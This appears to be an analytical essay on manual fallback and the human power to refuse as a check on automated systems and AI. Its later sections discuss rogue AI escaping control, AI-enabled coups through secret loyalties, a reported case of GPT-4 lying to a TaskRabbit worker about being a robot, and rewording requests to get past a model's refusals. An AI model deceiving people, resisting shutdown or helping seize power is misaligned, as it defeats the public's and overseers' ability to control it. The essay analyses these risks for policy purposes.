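NHTSA wants to change its brake pedal rule mainly because the rule blocks designs that have no use for a pedal. Companies can apply for exemptions, but the agency hopes its rule changes will make individual exemptions unnecessary, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Transport Topics reports that General Motors gave up its Origin vehicle in 2024 partly because of uncertainty about its missing controls. Tesla's Cybercab would benefit from the change. Safety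 is another reason for the change. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a passenger could press a pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the driving system.

In a footnote to the proposal, NHTSA takes no position on how a passenger could tell the car to stop or how the car should respond. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* argues that the agency should design a substitute while removing the pedal. AAMVA (2026), which represents vehicle licensing and enforcement officials in the United States and Canada, wants NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and emergency crews, and to delay the change until it has set rules for passenger stops. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked the agency to withdraw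 the proposal. It also says that some vehicles, including those in public transport, will always need an operator, so it has jobs to protect as well as safety concerns.

The loss of the pedal probably matters less to passengers than these objections suggest. A Waymo rider isn't allowed in the driver's seat and normally presses a button to have the car pull over.

Emergency crews often have the opposite problem, a driverless car that has stopped and won't move. In July, NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, said crews don't bring extra people to drive such cars away, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), NACTO makes the same complaint on behalf of city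 transport departments.

To move a stopped car, a person needs more than a brake pedal. They need a steering wheel and an accelerator, or at least a way to release the brakes and push. The proposal requires a parking brake that holds the car on a steep slope by mechanical means, even if the power fails. This keeps a robotaxi that has lost power from rolling downhill, but it also prevents a fire crew from pushing the car out of their engine's way unless the maker provides a release they can reach.

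The best objection is that if the brake rule takes effect soon, cars without pedals could be on the road for two years or more before any rule covers how the people in or around them can stop or move them. NHTSA plans to use its powers over defects to deal with passenger stops for now, and performance standards later. Morrison hopes to finish the first standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

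Railways offer a precedent for keeping both kinds of control. According to ERA's *Emergency braking command*, European requirements cover braking by the on-board signalling system and independent devices for commanding the emergency brake. On many modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm in a tunnel alerts the staff, who can keep the train moving until it reaches a safer place. A robotaxi could handle a passenger's request similarly, which would answer NHTSA's concern about accidental braking.

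### Three recoveries that needed human hands

| | Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | Norsk Hydro, March 2019 | CrowdStrike update, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Attackers opened circuit breakers | Ransomware encrypted company computers | A faulty update crashed Windows computers |
| Scale | About 225,000 customers without power | About 22,000 computers at 170 sites | About 8.5 million computers |
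| Time to recover | Power back within about six hours; control rooms impaired for months | Most production back within weeks; computer systems took months | About 97% of computers back in six days |
| Who did the work | Substation crews | Plant workers, including some who had retired | IT staff, mostly at each customer |
| What they relied on | Switches that worked by hand | Manual controls and printed orders | Physical access and recovery keys |

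In Ukraine, attackers took over computers at three regional electricity companies. Staff at one company watched the attackers move the cursor and open breakers, and couldn't regain control. The attackers then wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff couldn't close the breakers from the control rooms. Crews drove out and closed them by hand.

The Ukrainian companies had automated their substations without removing the manual switches, and their crews still knew how to use them. Some American substations would have been harder to restore because they lacked manual backup. In 2019, the US Congress ordered research into protecting the grid with simpler equipment, including manual controls, partly because of what had happened in Ukraine.

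After a ransomware attack, Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, isolated its plants from the network and refused to pay the ransom. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. Output in the division that shapes aluminium into parts for customers fell to about half of normal in the first days because it depended more on computers. Within about a week, most of that division was back at 70–80% of normal. Workers used paper copies of orders, and retired employees came back to help run the lines the old way. The attack still cost the company roughly $70 million.

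Retired employees are only a temporary fallback. A plant that automated a task five years ago can phone the people who used to do it, but after 30 years there may be nobody left to call.

CrowdStrike, an American security company whose software runs on computers in airlines, hospitals and banks, withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes. But many of the crashed computers couldn't start properly to download the correction. Somebody had to restart each one in a special mode and delete a file, often after typing a 48-digit key to unlock the disk. If every crashed computer took 15 minutes to repair, the work would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or a week for 53,000 people. The true figure was probably lower, because some computers recovered after repeated restarts and tools on USB sticks sped up the repair of others.

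In the first two cases, people did the machines' work until the computers were running again. After the CrowdStrike failure, they mainly repaired the machines, though they also did some work on paper. Airline staff in India, for example, wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up with the disruption. A clerk can write a boarding pass, but nobody can work out on paper where thousands of pilots and cabin crew should be next, so coordination may be harder to do by hand than any single task it covers.

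### Why a stop costs more as manual fallback decays

A manager who suspects a serious fault has to weigh the cost of stopping against the harm of carrying on. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *H* is the harm a stop would prevent and *C* is the cost of stopping, then a stop is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

Suppose a company would lose $10 million a day if all its work stopped, and a stop would last two days. The stop would cost $1 million if people could do 95% of the work by hand, and $20 million if they could do none of it. If a suspected fault could do $100 million of damage, the manager should stop the service at a 1% chance that the fault is real in the first case, but wait until the chance reaches 20% in the second.

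Reaching that much certainty takes time. Suppose each manager starts with a 0.5% suspicion that the fault is real, and each hour of investigation doubles the odds. The company with a good fallback stops the service after about one hour, and the other company stops it after more than five and a half. Both managers are behaving sensibly, but the fault has over four more hours to spread at the second company. A manager who also fears being blamed for a false alarm would wait even longer.

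Cutting manual drills therefore slows recovery and makes managers hesitate longer before stopping an automated service. Their hesitation stays hidden until a service needs to be stopped.

Norsk Hydro's response fits this pattern. The company quickly cut its plants off from the network, and its smelters could keep running without it. If an aluminium smelter stops for several hours, the molten metal can freeze in its cells, so a company that couldn't run its smelters by hand would have had a strong reason to delay. But one case can't establish how much the manual fallback influenced the decision. Better evidence would come from comparing many companies under attack to see whether those with rehearsed manual procedures shut down their systems sooner.

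Some of the people who could take over an automated service's work may be outside the company. If Waymo suspended its service, its passengers could still call a taxi. Replacing its 400,000 weekly rides would take about 5,000 drivers, each giving two rides an hour for 40 hours a week. If Waymo had 20,000 cars, each giving as many rides as now, replacing them would take about 33,000 drivers. If human drivers leave the trade because robotaxis have taken their customers, a city could lose this fallback even if Waymo lays off no one.

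Smaller interventions, like those Herrmann proposes, also keep the cost down, but only when the company can find the fault and stop it from spreading.

### Could anyone stop an AI that had spread worldwide?

The cost of stopping is highest when a fault has already reached everything. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an AI that is spreading across the world's computers, can survive without human maintainers and threatens people on a large scale. He looks for responses that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice:

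- **Electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions high above the ground could damage electronics below. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 of them. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for a first strike.
- **Shutting down the internet.** The government could try to disable the systems that route traffic or translate website names into numerical addresses.
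- **AI against AI.** Specialised programs could compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Nobody has built them, and they might themselves get out of control.

An internet shutdown is the best test of the argument about manual fallback. Vermeer warns that without preparation it would do massive economic harm and significantly damage people's well-being, because power, finance, traffic control and public safety all use the internet. A shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet, which is hard if they have no other way to reach one another. Vermeer compares harms in the same way for an electromagnetic pulse, a more extreme measure that he says must hurt the AI more than it hurts humanity's ability to respond.

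If every hospital and power company could work on paper, an internet shutdown would be easier to survive, and so easier to order, but many of the obstacles Vermeer describes would remain. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the internet's central name servers have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to shut those servers down. Most name lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through by other routes.

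Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he suggests authorities might prefer them where they can identify the target. Manual fallback should help most with these measures, because they are technically feasible and the main question is whether anyone will accept the disruption in time.

RAND also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which four groups played the president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack and later learned that rogue AI agents had caused it. The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so uncertainty about the cause could delay a shutdown even when everyone agrees that the threat is real. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a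 plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

An exercise like this is better evidence of what decision-makers would miss than of what would succeed. Still, the players' requests fit Vermeer's conclusion that governments need to coordinate before a crisis. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and proposes that countries build an "off switch" in advance, meaning the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activity.

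### Can a second machine replace manual fallback?

Keeping thousands of people trained for work they almost never do is expensive, and people working by hand are slow and make mistakes. A company could instead install a second automated system that takes over when the first one fails. If each system is unavailable 1% of the time and they fail independently, both are unavailable at the same time only 0.01% of the time, which few manual procedures could match.

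But the two systems may share a fault. If one failure in ten disables both at once, they are unavailable together about 0.11% of the time, 11 times the figure from the simple calculation. A third copy with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared faults disable it too.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two identical navigation computers running the same software. Both failed within a tenth of a second of each other when a number grew too large for the software to handle, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after takeoff. The CrowdStrike update similarly disabled spare computers along with the main ones wherever both ran Windows and received the same file.

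Different designs reduce this risk. Computers running macOS or Linux didn't crash in July 2024, and airlines that didn't use CrowdStrike's software flew more or less normally. A backup can also be much simpler than the system it replaces. For example, a traffic light can flash red when its controller fails. Microsoft has since introduced a way to repair some Windows computers remotely when they can't start, so a repeat of the 2024 failure should take fewer people to fix.

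Redundant automation therefore protects well against random breakdowns and against faults that designers know how to confine to one system. It protects less well against an attacker, who can look for anything the systems share, such as a supplier, a network or an administrator's password. It would protect even less against a misbehaving AI if the backup ran on a copy of the same model, since the copy would probably have the same flaw.

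Many workers can also be unavailable at once, as in an epidemic or a strike. But a bad software update doesn't stop a crew from driving to a substation and operating it by hand. People are therefore most valuable as a backup for the few functions that a society can't do without for even a day, such as restoring power, treating emergencies and keeping water clean. They can only serve as a backup if the manual controls are still there and somebody has practised using them.

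## What power to refuse is lost when people are no longer needed?

A repair crew that can restore a city's electricity by hand can also refuse to do it. When a project can't go ahead without certain people's work, they have some say in whether it happens, even if no law gives them one. According to the refusal argument, this ability to refuse restrains anyone who tries to seize or misuse power.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a former official, chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants ignored his instructions, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and a general strike shut down much of the city's transport, water and power. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the government buildings, but too few people would help him govern, and he gave up after four days.

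Leaks differ from strikes and disobedience because they depend on how many people know about a plan. Even a clerk with no part in it can expose it after seeing one document. A leader who can replace strikers still can't make a plan secret again by dismissing the person who leaked it.

### How many people does it take to stop a project?

Suppose a project needs *n* people and any one of them can stop it by refusing. If each refuses with probability *r*, whatever the others do, the chance that it meets no refusal is

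(1 − *r*)ⁿ

| Essential people | No refusal if *r* is 1% | No refusal if *r* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If each person has a 1% chance of refusing, a project that needs 1,000 people will almost certainly meet a refusal, while one that needs ten usually won't. The 1% is only illustrative and may be far too high for leaks. Using three exposed secrets, the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) made a deliberately low estimate of about four leaks a year for every million insiders. At that rate, 1,000 people would have a 96% chance of keeping a secret for ten years.

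As the second column shows, threats that cut the refusal rate from 1% to 0.1% help the project as much as needing a tenth as many people. But guards and informers can refuse too, so a ruler who relies on them needs more people in total. Machines that did the watching and punishing would remove the need for these extra people.

People also copy one another's decisions to obey or refuse. If the 1,000 work in 20 teams and each team obeys or refuses as a whole, there are only 20 separate decisions, and nobody refuses 82% of the time. Imitation can also spread refusal. In a model of riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, the first of 100 people riots unprompted, the second joins after seeing one person riot, the third after seeing two, and so on until everyone has joined. If the second person waits to see two people instead of one, only the first person riots. Two armies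 whose soldiers hold almost the same opinions could therefore respond to the same order in opposite ways.

The biggest problem for the model is that people who refuse can be replaced. If 20 substitutes are available, a project that needs 1,000 people stalls only about 0.2% of the time, even if the substitutes are just as likely to refuse. In 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his men they could opt out of shooting the Jews of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward at first. Although that was more than 2% of the men, the others went ahead and killed about 1,500 people.

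### Did coal give workers more power than oil?

In *Carbon democracy*, Mitchell (2009) argues that the way people moved fuel helped shape modern democracy. In the late nineteenth century, coal travelled to railways, ports and factories along a few narrow routes, with many workers at the main junctions. Miners worked out of sight of managers and made many of their own decisions about the work. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. When railway workers and dockers joined them, they could threaten a whole country's energy supply. Mitchell thinks this threat helped push owners and their political allies into accepting welfare programmes and votes for all.

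Oil needed fewer workers than coal for the same energy. Underground pressure brought it to the surface, where managers could watch the crews, and pipelines and pumping stations took over from railways. Tankers could change course, so if a strike closed one oilfield, a company could send ships to another, whereas coal usually had only one main route. Mitchell reports that American planners used Marshall Plan money to move Europe towards oil, partly to weaken its coal miners.

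Workers could still disrupt the oil supply at certain points. In 1948, Iraqi workers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline. They held out for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. During a strike at Haifa in 1936, British authorities brought in naval engineers to run the trains and other workers to run the port and refinery. The simple model leaves out both coercion, as at K3, and replacement, as at Haifa.

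Historians have challenged Mitchell's account. Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, whose book Dunlap (2025) reviews, objects that Mitchell compares coal and oil at different moments in their history and neglects the international coal trade, which was still larger than the oil trade in the 1950s. In Fressoz's view, the army, redundancies and foreign coal defeated the miners. Foreign coal also lets employers get round a strike, so this objection weakens the case for oil's special role more than the idea that workers lose power when employers can do without them.

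Coal didn't always bring democracy. *Coal mining, resource anxieties, and regimes of governance* (Spiro, 2024) collects historians' comments on Victor Seow's study of Fushun, a huge mine in Manchuria under Japanese and then Chinese control. Its Japanese managers built up surveillance of the workers. Seow counts 26 major strikes between 1914 and 1930, but the few that succeeded were isolated and lasted at most three days.

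In Iran, by contrast, strikes by tens of thousands of oil workers paralysed the state in 1978–79 and helped bring down the Shah, as Jafari describes in *Reasons to Revolt* (2014). Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* puts the industry at about 2.3% of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or roughly 81,000 people. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) argues that the scale of the strikes undermines the claim that oil's physical properties prevent workers from organising. It adds that the strikers never created an independent organisation, so they could stop the old government but not decide what replaced it. Red Pepper reports that the Iranian state has more recently pushed permanent oil staff into insecure contract work, and that these workers have become more reluctant to strike.

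The size of a workforce therefore doesn't determine whether it has a veto. In November 2026, a union local of about 250 security guards threatened to strike at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the guards were only about 2% of their union's workforce there, but the terminals in the dispute handled about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's. Thousands of dockworkers might have refused to cross the guards' picket lines. The employers announced a tentative agreement on 21 November, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026). The guards' power came mostly from other people's willingness to stop work, so a picket line would give them less power at a port where automatic cranes had replaced those people.

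### What the dockworkers won

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts can halt shipping by refusing to work, and they have used that power to protect the jobs it depends on. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) shut down container shipping for three days in their first coastwide strike since 1977. Fortune (2025) puts the number of strikers at 45,000, while Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* puts it at 20,000. They went back to work after employers agreed to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, and the two sides agreed on automation terms the following January.

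The longshoremen's contract bars equipment "devoid of human interaction". The union and the employers must agree on any new technology or go to arbitration, and employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025), which claims the contract provides "full protections against automation".

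That claim is too strong. At one New Jersey terminal, cranes already do part of each lift on their own and workers finish it by video, so one person can handle several cranes. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. If a crane runs day and night, one extra job adds, on average, less than a quarter of a person at any given time.

The new jobs in New Jersey are in maintenance, which changes workers' power to refuse as well as their work. A strike by crane operators stops containers moving at once, but when mechanics strike, the cranes keep working until enough of them break. If that takes three weeks, the strikers need three weeks' savings before the employer feels much pressure. The longer machines can run unattended, the weaker a strike is, even if the machines eventually need people.

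Labor Notes, which supports unions, says that employers want automation partly to weaken strikes. Fortune reports that port operators argue American ports are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. Employers could have both motives. The contract expires in September 2030, when the union will have to defend its terms with whatever power its members still have.

### Could a small group stage a coup with AI?

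Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, interviews Davidson about it, beginning with how people stage a coup without AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To take and hold a country, a leader needs soldiers, officials and experts, some of whom may refuse.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work.
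3. A small group could control that AI.
4. Therefore a small group, or even one person, could seize power without much human support.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could let one person or a small group take control. The head of a state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that persists after the army or civil service adopts it. Or one group could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. They recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful systems so they can check one another.

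One published reply is that an AI that seizes a country for someone and then hands over power has at least done what its user wanted. On this view, a human takeover makes an AI takeover less likely. The counterargument is that anyone who attempted such a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because they would have to trust the AI with the means to seize power and would have too few human helpers to control it. That risk could deter a cautious plotter, but probably not a reckless one.

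The second premise also depends on robots. Robots that can't yet reliably handle cables and bedding couldn't occupy a capital, so plotters still need soldiers, although armed drones reduce the number. AI could weaken the restraint sooner in office work, because a leader who no longer needed analysts, programmers and lawyers would have fewer people to persuade, and fewer who knew enough about the plan to leak it.

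### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose the power to refuse without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than voting or buying, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

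They describe how people could lose this influence over the state. Governments now get most of their revenue from taxes on people's work, and their soldiers and police can refuse orders. If AI companies supplied the revenue and machines provided the security, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Competition adds to this risk, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies that grow rich this way can then lobby against rules that would slow them down.

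Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, neither of which requires an AI that disobeys its owner. In the milder one, people live well on dividends or public payments but have less and less say. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food, because AI systems outbid them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such scenarios and notes that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Progress could stall, or people could slow it. Others argue that people would notice what was happening and use their votes, property and AI advisers to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures reinforce one another. For example, a government might want to protect its citizens' economic power, but companies gain from automation and would use their wealth to influence that government.

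Retired people are a partial counterexample. Employers don't need them, but many democracies pay them large public pensions because they vote. However, those countries still need the retirees' children and grandchildren, who also expect to retire one day. Nobody knows whether a vote would protect people as well if no one of any age were needed.

Oil states offer another test, since their governments can live on oil instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they don't rely on taxes. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did have this effect after the 1970s, when governments took control of the revenue. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil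 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals and army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

### People who take instructions from software

People can be needed for a job without knowing what it is for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium for the atomic bomb, most of them without knowing the purpose of their work. Their managers had divided the work so that each person saw only a small part.

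Software can divide work in the same way. On RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, AI agents can hire people for errands such as collecting a parcel. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve an online puzzle designed to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker was free to refuse but didn't know that the request came from software, which might have been a reason to do so.

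The refusal model can include workers who don't know what a project is for. Suppose only one worker in 100 understands the purpose of a harmful project, and 1% of those who understand refuse. The chance that any given worker refuses is then 0.01%, and a project with 1,000 workers meets no refusal 90% of the time, about the same as a project with ten workers who all understand. Estimates of how many people AI needs are therefore of little use in judging the refusal argument unless they also cover what those people know. Someone who carries out one errand is also easy to replace.

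People who take instructions from software keep some power to refuse. Deliveroo riders in London, who get their jobs through an app, struck in 2016 over a new pay scheme, and the company let them keep their old terms. Each rider could see their own pay, and they met outside the same restaurants. Workers hired by an AI for seemingly unrelated errands may never meet. A law requiring AI agents to identify themselves and the person or company behind them would help, as would records that let investigators see how the errands fit together.

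### What would people lose by keeping the veto?

Much of the work that gave people power was dreadful. An explosion at the Courrières mine in France killed about 1,100 people in 1906. Mitchell quotes the writer Lewis Mumford, who compared stokers shovelling coal on steamships to galley slaves and welcomed the oil engines that freed them. Keeping people in such jobs so they could threaten to leave would be a cruel way to protect democracy. Automation can also make goods cheaper and reduce any small group's power to block everyone else's food or medicine.

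People also refuse good orders. After the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, many southern officials resisted, and Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools from 1959 to 1964 rather than integrate them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government might bring less crime, less low-level corruption and better services. A machine that issues every permit on time and without a bribe would help people who need permits, and most official work is more like issuing permits than carrying out a coup.

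The case for keeping people is therefore stronger for some positions than for others. Replacing a stoker removes a dangerous job and only slightly weakens any strike. The loss is much greater with officers who could refuse to arrest a parliament, even though replacing them may save less money.

### Could anything replace the lost veto?

Law can forbid the misuse of automated power, but a court order works only if someone carries it out. If a government controls the machines that enforce judgments, its judges have no one else to enforce a ruling against it.

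**Ownership** would help if many people held shares in the companies that run AI. They would have an income without working, and perhaps a vote on how the machines operate. Income alone wouldn't give them a veto, because a government that controls the police can stop the payments. Shareholders would need a practical way to block a decision, and the largest owners might outvote everyone else.

**Elections** let people remove leaders without stopping work, but they also rely on people who can refuse. In January 2021, President Donald Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, and Raffensperger declined. If software counted the votes and machines guarded the buildings, the result might depend on whoever controlled both.

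**Machines that refuse unlawful orders** are the most direct substitute. Anthropic wants Claude to act as one of the "many hands", and the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) have proposed that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users don't want them to. Such a machine could do better than people because it has no family to threaten and no pension to lose. If it reliably refused, a plotter would gain nothing by having a million copies.

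But a model has to refuse very reliably, because a user can keep trying. If it refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and a plotter words the request in 100 different ways, the chance that it refuses all 100 is only 37%, assuming the attempts are independent. A general asked 100 times to help with a coup would remember the earlier requests and might report them. A fresh copy of a model doesn't remember earlier requests, so they go unnoticed unless its operator keeps records and somebody reads them. The plotter may also be able to retrain the model or switch to another one.

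Somebody also has to decide which orders the machine should refuse. If the developer decides, a private company gains a veto over the government, which is close to the security risk that an American court accepted in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If the government decides, it can remove the refusals that would restrain it. Several models from different developers would make a change to any one of them less dangerous, though models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses.

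A country could also keep a few people in positions where they can stop the most dangerous actions, such as deploying armed robots at home or retraining the models that run them. Under the simple model, ten people would each have to refuse 63% of the time to match 1,000 people who each refuse 1% of the time. Ordinary employees would refuse far less often than that. People with secure jobs, full access to the records and backing from different institutions might refuse often enough, as long as the person they are supposed to restrain can't choose their replacements.
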